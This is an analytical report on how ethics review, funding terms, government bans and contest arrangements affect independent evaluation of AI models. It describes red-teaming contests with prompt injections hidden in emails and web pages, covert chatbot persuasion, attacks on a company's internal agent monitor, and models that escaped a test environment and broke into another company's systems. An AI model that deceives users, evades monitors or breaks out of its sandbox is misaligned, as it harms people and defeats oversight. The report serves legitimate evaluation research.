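In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied hidden persuasion with people who had agreed to take part. They built their own chatbot, recruited registered voters in three US states to use it, and assigned 3,160 of them to groups. In one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing that it had been told to. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of a single openly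 persuasive conversation.

Participants gave informed consent at the start. According to the ethics statement, the researchers told them how long the study would last, what it paid and that they might encounter persuasive information, but not which topic the chatbot would raise or which side it would take. The ethics offices at Yale and Columbia both found the study exempt. A monitoring system alerted the researchers to sensitive or unsafe conversations so that they could respond.

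| | Zurich experiment | Velez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where | A public forum that other people ran | The researchers' own chatbot |
| Consent | None | Before the study began |
| What people knew | They believed they were debating with people | They knew they were using AI and might meet persuasion |
| Personal background | Guessed from users' posts | Surveys, voter records and notes that users chose to supply |
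| Ethics review | Non-binding advice | Exempt at two universities |

Participants were still deceived, but the consent process let them refuse and told them roughly what they were agreeing to. The exemption is still open to question. The ethics statement does not identify the category the universities used, and eight weeks is a long time if they relied on the exemption for "brief" interventions. For the exemption to cover deception, participants must also have agreed to be misled or kept unaware. Whether a warning about persuasive information meets that requirement depends on the wording of the consent form.

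Because the researchers asked for consent first, they had to invite 4.97 million voters to enroll 4,423, fewer than one in a thousand. Velez and colleagues say the effect may have been weaker partly because participants knew they were in a study. The Zurich team used the same concern about realism to justify secrecy. But researchers can learn much without secrecy. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, in which AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers.

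### Whether review is too slow or too weak

The cases here give more evidence of weak review than of slow review. The Zurich committee gave its advice about seven months before the experiment began, and the researchers ignored much of it. In another case, ethical approval did not prevent distress. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* reports that a team led by Minna Lyons of Liverpool John Moores University had approval for its study of an online community, but retracted the paper in December 2025 after complaints from that community.

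Many studies of online communities may get no ethics review. The same article cites a 2021 analysis in which only 13.9% of the Reddit studies examined mentioned an ethics board or something similar. Some of the rest may have been exempt, or their authors may not have reported the review.

But the contests and trials described here all went ahead, so they are weak evidence about delay. A team that gave up while waiting for a board would have published nothing. The Common Rule sets no deadline for a decision, and separate approvals for each stage at Washington, or for each change of model at Michigan, could slow a project. Delay would matter most for a contest with a fixed date or an audit of a model the provider is about to replace.

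Faster review would not address harms that boards never consider. Organisers could address those harms without extending the Common Rule. A small group that includes a security specialist could check the plans for testers' wellbeing, bystanders and publication.

To measure delay, universities could publish the dates each AI study was submitted and decided, its level of review, the changes the board required and whether the researchers withdrew. Comparing these records with those of similar studies that do not use AI would show whether AI adds to the wait. To find out whether review prevents harm, organisers would have to record complaints, distress and leaks in the same way at contests with and without ethics review. They would also need to count dropouts, since people upset by what they saw may leave without complaining.

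## How funding conditions limit who can test and publish

University teams often need outside support to run an evaluation. A federal agency, a charity or an AI company may provide money, and a government institute may offer an unfunded partnership. Each kind of support comes with an agreement that can limit who works on the evaluation, what they test and what they publish.

### Federal grants

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's academic computer science, leaves researchers a lot of freedom. Its current grant conditions give the university "full responsibility for the conduct of the project" (NSF, 2026). NSF does not approve papers before publication. Universities can normally keep the rights to their researchers' inventions, while the government gets a licence.

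NSF's rules push researchers towards publishing. For awards made since 22 January 2026, authors must deposit their papers in a public archive on publication and can no longer wait 12 months, according to the University of Maine's *National Science Foundation Policy Update (NSF PAPPG 24-1 Supplement 2)*. The conditions also cover data sharing, so a team that expects to collect dangerous jailbreaks should agree with NSF in advance on what to withhold.

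The rules on foreign links mostly concern disclosure. Universities must report foreign funding, and NSF requires a certification about "malign" foreign talent programmes, through which governments such as China's recruit researchers. These rules do not bar foreign students or postdocs from a team, but a dispute over disclosure can halt the team's funding. *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross, 2026) reports that in April 2026 NSF suspended 18 grants to researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, claiming that they had not disclosed enough about foreign funding. A contest with foreign sponsors gives a university more foreign funding to track.

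A bigger risk is that the agency will end the grant early. An earlier revision of NSF's conditions emphasised its power to end awards that no longer served its goals or priorities. In April 2025 NSF used such a power to cancel hundreds of grants, and listed misinformation and diversity among the subjects that no longer fitted its priorities. A project testing whether chatbots spread false claims or treat racial groups differently could easily fall under either heading. NASA has since strengthened its termination terms and can now end some awards by citing "the national interest", according to the University of Maine's *NASA Updates Grant & Cooperative Agreement Terms and Conditions (GCAT)*.

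The White House budget office and 41 other agencies want to go further by amending the rules for federal grants in general, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). The proposed wording, which Greenberg Traurig quotes, would let an agency end a grant that did not suit the government's aims at the time. A team could therefore lose its grant because the government's priorities had changed, even if it had done everything it promised. A one-off contest might finish before that happened, but an evaluation platform that relies on grants to pay its staff could run long enough to face several such changes.

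### NIST's agreements with its partners

NIST, the US standards agency, works with universities and companies through a consortium. Members sign a cooperative research and development agreement, which lets a federal laboratory share staff and equipment with a partner but not give it money. NIST's influence over a member university therefore comes from offering it a place in the consortium.

In March 2025, *WIRED* reported that NIST had revised this agreement for partners of its AI Safety Institute. According to EMEA Tribune's reprint of the report, *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, NIST dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. It asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The revised agreement also left out work on labelling synthetic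 content and tracing where content came from.

The changes applied to the work that signatories of the agreement did for the consortium. A member university could still study fairness with its own money or a charity's. The new wording is good evidence of what NIST wanted from its partners, but it does not show that any university dropped a test.

NIST amended the agreement again in 2026. In May it removed "safety" from the consortium's name and told existing members that they had to sign an amendment. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* presents the change as part of a continuing shift in approach under President Trump.

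Some safety subjects remained after the name change. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* list six areas of work, including a revived group on chemical and biological security. Another group, run with the intelligence research agency IARPA, studies misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and attacks on models.

The amended agreement is stricter about publicity and staff. Members may describe the consortium publicly only in a paragraph NIST has written, and they must send pieces such as op-eds to NIST for clearance. The FAQs do not specify whether this includes scientific papers. Foreign organisations may apply, but the agreement must name every person who contributes, even temporarily, and new people cannot start until NIST has signed an amendment. A contest with 500 entrants would be very hard to run under these terms. NIST's paragraph also states that NIST does not evaluate commercial products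 under the consortium, so a university would probably have to audit a named commercial model outside the consortium.

Britain narrowed its priorities at about the same time, in February 2025, when its AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and stopped focusing on bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Fortune (2025) that the narrower approach risked leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". The British decision concerned the institute's own programme and affects universities mainly through the subjects it will support, whereas NIST changed an agreement that its partners had already signed.

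### A right to review and a right to block

A company that sponsors research often asks to see the paper before publication. A right to review typically gives it 30 to 60 days to point out its confidential information or ask for time to file a patent, after which the researchers can publish. The company can keep the findings secret if the contract lets it block publication.

A drug trial at the University of California, San Francisco, shows how a funder's right to block publication can delay findings. The maker of Synthroid, a thyroid drug, paid Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the university, to compare it with cheaper versions. The contract required the company's written consent before publication. Dong found that the drugs were equivalent, and a leading medical journal accepted the paper. She withdrew it in January 1995 under threat of legal action, after the university's lawyers said they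 could not defend her. The paper appeared in 1997.

A company that sponsors a test of its own AI model has an interest in the result. If it can block bad results, readers cannot put much trust in the good ones, because they don't know what else the team found. Universities also have other reasons to refuse clauses that let a sponsor block publication. Students and junior staff need publications for their degrees and careers, and a team that accepts such a clause can lose the exclusion from export controls for open research.

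Even a funder's right to review a paper can make it less useful when models change quickly. A 60-day review after the usual 90 days of confidentiality for a jailbreak would delay the paper by about five months, and the provider might have replaced the model by then. The team could cut the delay to 90 days by running the two periods at the same time.

### Charity grants

Charities usually have no product to protect, so they have less reason to want control over a paper. The Gates Foundation, which funds a lot of university research but is not mainly an AI safety funder, requires open publication, for example. It generally lets grantees keep their inventions, as long as they make them available to poor people at an affordable price. Its standard agreement also lets it stop paying if it is not reasonably satisfied with progress or if the grantee's leadership changes significantly.

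American tax law penalises private foundations for earmarking grants for lobbying, so a team that wanted to campaign for a law based on its findings would have to pay for the campaign with other money. Charities also influence research by choosing which subjects to fund. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which supplied prize money for the SaTML contest, has concentrated its AI funding on catastrophic risks. A team studying everyday errors in a benefits office's chatbot might have to find another funder.

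### Bans on Chinese models

Some state restrictions on Chinese AI apply regardless of how a university funds its research. In January 2025, Texas Governor Greg Abbott banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from state devices, including those of public universities. The Texas law behind an earlier TikTok ban allows exceptions for law enforcement and information security, but not for research in general. If the same exceptions applied to DeepSeek, a university might be able to justify testing it for security flaws, but would have more trouble justifying a study of its political bias.

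The Knight Institute challenged the TikTok ban in court on behalf of a group of researchers, who said it prevented professors from studying and teaching about the app. A federal judge, Robert Pitman, dismissed the case in December 2023. He found the ban reasonable, partly because professors could still use TikTok on their own devices away from state networks. The same reasoning would push people who test DeepSeek towards personal accounts, where they may not have the university's legal support or insurance.

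A team can also download DeepSeek's weights and run the model on a computer that sends nothing to China. There is little reason for a ban meant to protect data to cover this use, but a university that bans a product by name may not exempt it.

The National Science Foundation's grant terms ban certain Chinese telecoms and video surveillance equipment, but not AI models. The defence authorisation act for 2026, however, requires the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek from its systems and restricts its use in defence contracts. The act allows case-by-case waivers for purposes that include research and testing, so a university would need permission before it could test DeepSeek under a defence contract.

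### The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude

Defence funding can also prevent a lab from using an American model. On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026) quotes Hegseth's order that no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Defence contractors and federally funded laboratories did not know what they could still do. Some teams froze new uses of Claude or separated their accounts by contract.

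According to Anthropic's chief executive, the formal designation was much narrower than that order and applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself (Amodei, 2026, *Where things stand with the Department of War*).

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the courts ruled differently on them. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that on 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not forbid contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion under the other law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

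The law in the appeals case lets an agency bar contracts with a supplier and subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work. Mayer Brown explains that the relevant clauses restrict using the product to perform the contract and require contractors to report any covered use within three business days. The government has acknowledged in court that the designation does not bar commercial use outside covered defence work. A university with such a clause in a defence contract therefore has to keep Claude out of that project, but the designation does not stop it from testing Claude with other funding.

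The position for defence grants is less clear, because the court's summary of the law and Mayer Brown's advice both refer to contracts. The University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB) nevertheless prohibits the use of Claude within Microsoft Copilot on projects under Department of War grants, but allows it on other projects. It also bars standalone Claude from university data and university-managed systems, and will not pay for it. UAB cites evolving federal guidance and unresolved contract terms required of the university and the state, so the designation is only part of the explanation.

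UAB's notice lists no exception for research on Claude itself. A team there could test Claude through Copilot, but Microsoft's instructions and filters might affect the answers. One university's notice does not show how others have responded.

Certification forms could extend the restriction beyond what the law requires. Mayer Brown describes contractors asking their subcontractors to fully audit their internal systems and certify that they use no Anthropic products. A university that signed such a form for one defence project might have to end an unrelated audit of Claude in another department. Its contracts office would do better to certify only the defence project.

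### Free credits and independence

Free credits from an AI company usually come with fewer conditions than a sponsored research agreement, but the amounts can be small. OpenAI's researcher access programme, for example, has offered up to $1,000 in credits, valid for 12 months, to researchers in countries where the company's API is available.

Whether an evaluation is affordable without credits depends on the test, though supporters of credits argue that many would not be. Suppose a team sends a model 2,000 prompts, 50 times each, to catch rare failures. If each answer is 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and the provider charges $10 per million tokens, the answers cost $1,000. Testing four models at that price would cost $4,000, which a normal research grant could cover. Tests of AI agents can cost much more. If each attempt used five million tokens, 1,000 attempts on one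 model would cost $50,000 at the same price.

The affordability argument is therefore strong for large agent tests and for teams without grants, such as some of the African projects that used provider credits. It is weaker for an ordinary audit at a well-funded American university.

Critics worry that a team hoping for more credits will soften its findings. In medicine, a 2017 Cochrane review found that drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers were about a third more likely than other studies to reach favourable conclusions. But drug companies often help design the trials they pay for, while a provider that only gives credits has no formal say over the method or the paper. The comparison therefore gives the concern some support but doesn't show how large the effect would be in AI testing.

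Credits do the least harm when the provider grants a fixed amount before the test and the team has enough other money to finish. A platform that needs new credits every year is much more exposed, since the provider still controls the infrastructure. An intermediary can reduce the problem by deciding who gets the credits. NSF's pilot of a national AI research resource has tried a similar arrangement, with companies donating computing power and model access for researchers. The provider can still close an account, but it no longer has to decide whether its critics or its admirers get support.

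### What funders and universities could disclose

Readers learn very little from a line thanking a company for its support. Authors could state how much the company gave, when the credits expired, whether the company saw a draft and what changes it requested. Universities could publish the publication clauses they rejected, with sponsors' names removed if necessary. Federal agencies could give the reason for ending each grant, so readers could see whether AI evaluations had lost funding because of their subject.

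Providers hold the most useful evidence on credits. They could publish how often they renewed support for researchers who had reported serious flaws and for others with similar proposals. A much lower renewal rate for critics would strongly suggest that credits discourage criticism. Equal rates would be less conclusive, because some researchers might have softened their findings to keep their support. To check, an independent group could compare tests of the same model by teams that used the provider's credits and teams that paid for their own access.

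## Which institutional arrangements have worked

Five criteria help in judging an arrangement for outside evaluation: whether the organisers finished the work, whether they published the results, who carried the liability, who chose what to test, and whether someone could repeat the test without the AI company's consent. No arrangement tried so far does well on all five. Contests that had AI companies' help could test unreleased models, but the companies helped shape the tests. University platforms chose their own tests but mostly ran them on models that anyone could buy.

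| Arrangement | Finished? | Published? | Who carried the liability | Who chose the tests | Repeatable without consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan Arena | Yes, several times | Rankings yes, most attacks no | Largely the entrants | Gray Swan, governments and AI companies | Only in part |
| ARIA pilot | Yes | Yes | Unclear | NIST | Unclear |
| Singapore exercise | Yes | Yes | Unclear | The organisers | Mostly |
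| AI Cyber Challenge | Yes | Yes, with some data late | The entrants, by statute | DARPA's organisers | Yes, with paid accounts |
| Chatbot Arena | Still running | Yes | The project, later a company | Its users | Only for released models |
| HELM and Princeton's leaderboard | Yes | Yes, with the code | The university | The researchers | Yes, with paid accounts |

### Gray Swan Arena

Gray Swan is an AI security company with founders from Carnegie Mellon University. Its Arena is a website where people attack AI models for cash prizes. The first contest, in September and October 2024, had 631 participants, 25 models and $40,000 in prizes, according to Gray Swan.

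A much larger competition followed in March 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in a month, for $171,800 in prizes. They tried to make AI agents break their rules, for instance by showing a user another patient's medical records. The agents' tools were simulated, so no real records were at risk. About 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once on every task.

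Automated judges scored the entries first, and experts from the British institute could rule on appeals. The American institute became a co-judge, although Gray Swan (2025) announced this only four days before the contest closed. The companies had not yet released several of the 22 models, so a university with an ordinary account could not have tested those models.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later three-week contest in which participants hid attacks in the emails, web pages and code that an agent reads. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

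AI companies helped design the scenarios, and the paper's authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but not Google. Entrants saw only random names for the models, so they could not favour a particular one, but the companies still had a say in which harms the contest covered. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan and a senior author of the paper, also joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Outsiders can check only part of the ranking, though none of this means it is wrong.

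Gray Swan released the attack data in tiers. Each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The British and American government institutes received everything. The public got the test environment and 95 attacks on Alibaba's Qwen that had failed against every closed model. Other researchers can ask for an evaluation on the full benchmark. A university contest with a dangerous category could use the same tiers, though its foreign team members might still need clearance under export rules to see whatever data it withheld.

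Gray Swan's terms put most of the risk on entrants. The company accepts no liability to them for damage from a contest. Entrants must be 18 or over and pay their own taxes, and people in Russia, North Korea, Iran, Syria or Cuba cannot enter. Entrants also grant Gray Swan and its partners a permanent licence to use their entries for any purpose, and promise that no employment arrangement conflicts with that licence. A postdoc whose university claims rights in its employees' work would need to check whether they can make that promise before entering. On its *Security* page, Gray Swan promises not to sue people who report flaws in its own products, but this excludes third-party services, so it doesn't protect someone who tries the same attacks on a provider's own website.

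This arrangement appeals to academics because a company runs the platform and pays the prizes. Researchers affiliated with Carnegie Mellon and Oxford worked on the 2025 study without either university having to host its 2,000 outside participants.

The arrangement has also lasted. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* reports more than 23,000 testers, and its *Latest News* page announces a $300,000 challenge in October 2026, again with money from leading AI companies. Developers now use the Arena as a routine check. For example, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists it among the outside tests of the company's first open-weight model before release. But Gray Swan relies on AI developers for unreleased models and much of the prize money, so it can keep running contests in this form only while those developers want them.

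### Humane Intelligence and its public partners

Public bodies had more control over the exercises that the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran in late 2024. In the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) pilot, 457 enrolled participants attacked three language models online. NIST defined the three scenarios (a meal planner, a travel adviser and a film guide), so the models' developers did not decide what counted as a failure. NIST later published a report on the pilot.

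The organisers then picked a team from the 30 highest scorers for an event at CAMLIS, a cybersecurity conference in Virginia. Kennedy and colleagues report that four owners of AI products had applied to be tested and that the testers worked through six categories of risk. The researchers do not name the government partner, but *WIRED* reported in August 2025 that it was NIST and that the testers had found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave. NIST prepared a report but never released it. People familiar with the matter told the magazine that NIST had held back several AI documents for fear of a clash with the incoming Trump administration.

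The organisers had relied on a public body to publish the missing report, and that body's priorities changed. Neither liability nor access can explain why the report is missing, because the owners had volunteered their products and the testing was over. The findings might have been published if an agreement had let each partner publish separately after a fixed time.

Humane Intelligence worked with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, to test four AI models for bias across nine Asian countries and their languages. More than 50 specialists met in Singapore and more than 300 other people took part online. The agency published its report in February 2025. The models were Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Cohere's Aya and Singapore's own SEA-LION. Anyone can download the last three, so a university could repeat most of the exercise without asking a company.

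Kennedy and colleagues conclude that most countries or regions that develop AI could copy this kind of exercise. Several of these researchers worked on the events, so this is the organisers' own assessment, and their short paper gives few results. The exercises do show that a non-profit and a public agency can recruit hundreds of testers and finish on time when the tasks are fairly mild.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

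DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, is the best example of organisers settling publication in advance. Teams built AI systems that had to find and repair flaws in widely used software without human help. This was an easier case than a red-teaming contest because DARPA was testing the teams' systems, not the safety of a company's model, so the results were unlikely to embarrass a provider.

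DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) required finalists to release their systems as open-source software within two weeks of the final. If a team did not, DARPA could release the code itself. The rules exempted commercial products and anything a team had owned before the contest began. DARPA revised the open-source requirement twice in 2023, but teams knew the final version well before the semifinal in August 2024.

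Seven of the 42 entrants in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reached the final in August 2025. *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (DARPA, 2025) reports that their systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43. Four of the seven systems were available to the public that same day. DARPA said the others and the contest data would follow in the coming weeks.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *SoK* that the finalists had released their systems as required, but the researchers were still waiting for DARPA to officially release the competition data. The teams had to release their systems by a deadline or face a penalty, whereas DARPA had only announced that it planned to release the data.

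Many of the people who wrote the study belonged to the winning team or to Kudu Dynamics, which organised the contest, so it is not a neutral account, though it reports the contest's weaknesses openly. The logs served mainly for live scoring, and researchers often could not tell afterwards whether a system had been unable to find a flaw or had crashed. DARPA caught other problems early by correcting the design after the semifinal and holding three unscored rounds before the final. A university could also use a practice round to find out whether a provider's filters would suspend its account.

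The systems also found real flaws. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, and the later study reported 25. Kudu and two partner organisations reported them to the software's maintainers and kept the details secret until there was a fix or 90 days had passed.

A federal statute on prize contests requires entrants to accept all risks and waive claims against the government, except for wilful misconduct (FindLaw). They must also have insurance or show that they could pay claims themselves, and must indemnify the government against third-party claims (CustomsMobile). Many state universities cannot agree to indemnify the government. Shellphish, a team with researchers from Arizona State, still reached the final of DARPA's contest. DARPA's rules let a group of individuals enter without a university's backing, which may avoid the problem but leaves the individuals bearing the risk.

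The rules allowed people from any country to take part, subject to US sanctions, as long as each team had at least one American citizen or permanent resident and an official contact who met the same condition. The winner, Team Atlanta, combined Georgia Tech with Samsung Research and two South Korean universities.

AI companies supported the contest but did not run it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave $350,000 in credits for the final, and their staff could not compete as part of their jobs. Anyone can now rerun the finalists' systems, but a faithful repeat would need accounts with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which received about 94% of what the teams spent on language models.

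### Chatbot Arena's move out of Berkeley

Chatbot Arena began in spring 2023 as a project of students and academics at the University of California, Berkeley, and elsewhere. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a ranking, which AI companies began citing in their announcements. The ranking measures users' preferences more than safety, but in September 2024 the team also launched RedTeam Arena, a jailbreaking game.

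In April 2025 the founders announced that they were forming a company, which they said would give them the resources to improve the platform greatly. Until then, grants and donations had funded the project, including some from Google's data science site Kaggle and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In May the company raised $100 million, and the University of California's investment office was one of the two lead investors.

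The founders gave money and growth as their reasons. They did not blame contracts, liability or campus review, and there is no good evidence that legal obstacles made the project leave the university. The expense of running a free service for millions of people is enough to explain the decision.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper published at the end of April 2025 by researchers at Cohere, Princeton, Stanford and other institutions, found that the Arena let a few companies test unreleased versions of their models in private and publish only the best score. Meta had tried 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Longpre and Kapoor, who wrote the 2024 safe harbor paper, were among the researchers. The Arena's operators disputed some of the figures and said any provider could ask for private tests. Cohere competes on the Arena, so it had an interest in the argument.

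The practice began before the company existed, so incorporation did not cause it. The university project depended on AI companies for new models and had already given them an advantage. Incorporation may matter more from now on, because a company with investors needs revenue and AI developers are its obvious customers.

### Platforms that stayed on campus

Stanford's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) has remained a university project. Its first round, in November 2022, tested 30 models in 42 scenarios, and the team put the cost of commercial APIs at about $38,000. A safety version followed in November 2024 and tested 24 models on five sets of questions about risks such as fraud, violence and harassment.

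Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard is a similar project for AI agents. In October 2025 its team, which includes Kapoor, reported on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. The logs showed behaviour that a score would have hidden, such as some agents searching the internet for the benchmark itself instead of doing the task.

Both teams chose their own tests and released their code along with the results, so another group with ordinary accounts can repeat the work on any model still on sale. A provider could stop the next update by closing the university's account, but it could not withdraw what the team had already published.

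The evaluation platforms at Stanford and Princeton avoid many of the checks that a contest has to pass. The researchers send standard questions to the models themselves, so they have no entrants to screen, pay or protect, and the ethics board usually has no human subjects to consider. Both universities are private, so state laws against indemnity clauses do not bind them. A state university that copied Stanford's HELM might still be unable to accept the indemnity clause in a provider's contract.

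Developers can train on fixed questions once they are published, and a standard list reveals less than a determined attacker would. Universities that run evaluations on campus also still need companies' help. Three of the models in HELM's first round were closed to the public, and Stanford could test them only because their developers agreed.

### Evaluators inside the companies

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes two occasions when outsiders went into a company to find out whether it would notice if the AI agents it uses internally misbehaved, which tests through an API cannot show.

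In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the system that monitors its internal agents, and found several flaws that Anthropic had not known about. Anthropic fixed one of them within 24 hours. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

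Both reviews produced public reports. At OpenAI, however, the evaluators could not query the model involved, and the company could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the work. OpenAI did let them return when the planned two days proved too short. Each review required the company's consent, and so would repeating it.

The rest is still a proposal, backed by the promises that both companies' chief executives made in September 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous reviews, with detailed public reports at least every three months. The company could cut sensitive details from a report but not findings that merely made it look bad. The contract could include a safe harbor for work within the agreed scope, set out what happens if a court demands the evaluators' records, and preserve the evaluators' right to report wrongdoing.

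Universities would struggle to staff this kind of work. Few academics can spend months in a company's office. The proposal also discusses a waiting period before evaluators may join the company they assessed or one of its rivals, which would put off doctoral students who hope to work at one of these companies. Foreign postdocs might need an export licence to see a company's internal code. A smaller role would suit universities better. The proposal mentions that early pilots could use tests that outsiders design and the developer runs on unfinished versions of its models. A university laboratory could write such tests without sending anyone to the company, although it would have to trust the company to run them properly.

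### Access under European law

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from the largest online platforms and search engines, so access does not depend on a company's goodwill. The European Commission designates these services once they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, has no commercial interest in the outcome, discloses the project's funding, can protect the data and will publish the results free of charge. The regulator then sends the company a formal request for the data. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it does not have the data or because releasing them would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

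This vetted route opened on 29 October 2025. A separate part of Article 40 lets researchers collect data that are already public on these services. The Commission enforced that part in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million, partly because X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from scraping public data. Facebook relied on similar terms against Edelson and McCoy in New York, where no such law protected them.

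Article 40 can cover a chatbot inside a service the Commission has designated, such as Grok on X or the AI answers in Google Search, but it does not cover a separate chatbot until the Commission designates that one too. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, well over the threshold for designation, and the Commission said it was considering designation. It could designate the search feature without the rest of ChatGPT.

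Even if a chatbot were designated, its provider would have to give researchers data but would not have to let them attack the chatbot. The EU's detailed rules mention the results of companies' own tests of new features as data that researchers may request. A university could perhaps use the article to study how often a chatbot had given its users dangerous advice, but not to run 10,000 jailbreaks against the provider's wishes. The research must also concern systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children.

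Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models. They may skip outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or if they looked early and could not find a suitable evaluator.

The code's section on monitoring models after release is more useful to universities. Signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access, including to versions with the fewest safeguards. They promise no "legal or technical retaliation" for testing or publishing, which rules out account closures as well as lawsuits, provided that the evaluators follow certain rules, such as those on users' private data. A company normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days. As written, the section gives the chosen evaluators most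 of what Longpre and colleagues asked for in 2024.

The weak point is that each company judges evaluators' applications by its own published criteria, and the code does not specify how many evaluators are adequate. Signing is also voluntary, and Meta refused. These promises would matter most when a company dislikes a university's results, but no university is known to have used them in that situation.

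### What the successful arrangements have in common

Providers were cooperating with the contests before anyone attacked a closed model. Companies sponsored Gray Swan's contests, the product owners at CAMLIS had applied to take part, and AI developers gave DARPA's finalists credits. None of the organisers had to rely on a general safe harbor such as HackerOne's. These contests therefore provide little evidence of how providers would treat a large contest held without their cooperation.

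In each contest, a single company, non-profit or government agency, rather than a university, managed the platform, the rules and the entrants. Academics designed tasks, competed or analysed the results, which left campus contracts offices with much less to approve. Universities successfully hosted other platforms, but those had no outside entrants attacking models for prizes.

The organisers also limited the possible harm by using simulated tools, planted flaws or mild tasks, and by sending dangerous findings first to the people who could fix them. Their experience is less helpful for a contest about pathogens, where even a successful test produces something the organisers cannot safely publish.

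Publication was most reliable when someone had a specific duty to publish, as DARPA's finalists did, or when the researchers needed nobody's approval, as at Stanford and Princeton. The CAMLIS report, whose release depended on one agency's decision, was not published.

These features may not be why these arrangements worked. Contests that collapsed during legal review left no public record, and some may have had all of these features. The features can also conflict with evaluators' independence. AEF-1 expects evaluators to control their methods, but a provider that lends an unreleased model can ask for some control over the test.

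The hypothetical university contest could borrow much from these examples. A non-profit could hold the accounts and pay the prizes, with written permission from all four providers, while the academics chose the tasks and kept a contractual right to publish after a fixed period. The organisers would share successful biology attacks only with the providers and a government institute. If they added an open-weight model to the four commercial ones, another university could repeat at least that part of the contest without asking for permission.

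## Whether independent evaluation has suffered

Barriers to outside testing could do harm by leading researchers to run fewer evaluations, run narrower ones, finish them later or publish less candidly. The evidence is best for narrower evaluations. There is also good evidence of less candid publication, but it concerns evaluators who work inside AI companies. The evidence that university researchers have dropped or delayed AI tests is mostly testimony, and the best figures on dropped or delayed work come from research on social media.

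### Fewer evaluations

The clearest count of lost projects comes from people who study X. In February 2023 the company, then called Twitter, told researchers it would end free academic access to a tool that gave them about 10 million tweets a month. Sheila Dang of Reuters reports that the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 academic and civil society researchers that September at the news agency's request. Digital Watch's *X policies challenge social media researchers* lists 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that moved to other platforms. Mezha.Media adds that another 47 projects were continuing, though some researchers expected to collect less new data. If these groups don't overlap, researchers had cancelled about a fifth of the 151 projects.

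The breakdown counts projects, so it does not show how many of the 167 people changed their plans. It may also overstate the loss across the field because, according to Columbia Journalism Review, the coalition surveyed researchers affected by X's new policies.

The Japan Times (2023), which carried the Reuters story on the survey, attributes the cancellations and changes to X's limits on access. A majority of respondents also feared that X would sue them, but that was a separate finding. A later article in Tech Policy Press mistakenly combined the two, reporting that researchers had cancelled or changed over 100 studies "with most citing fear of being sued". X's new prices, which ran up to $42,000 a month, could end a project even without a legal threat.

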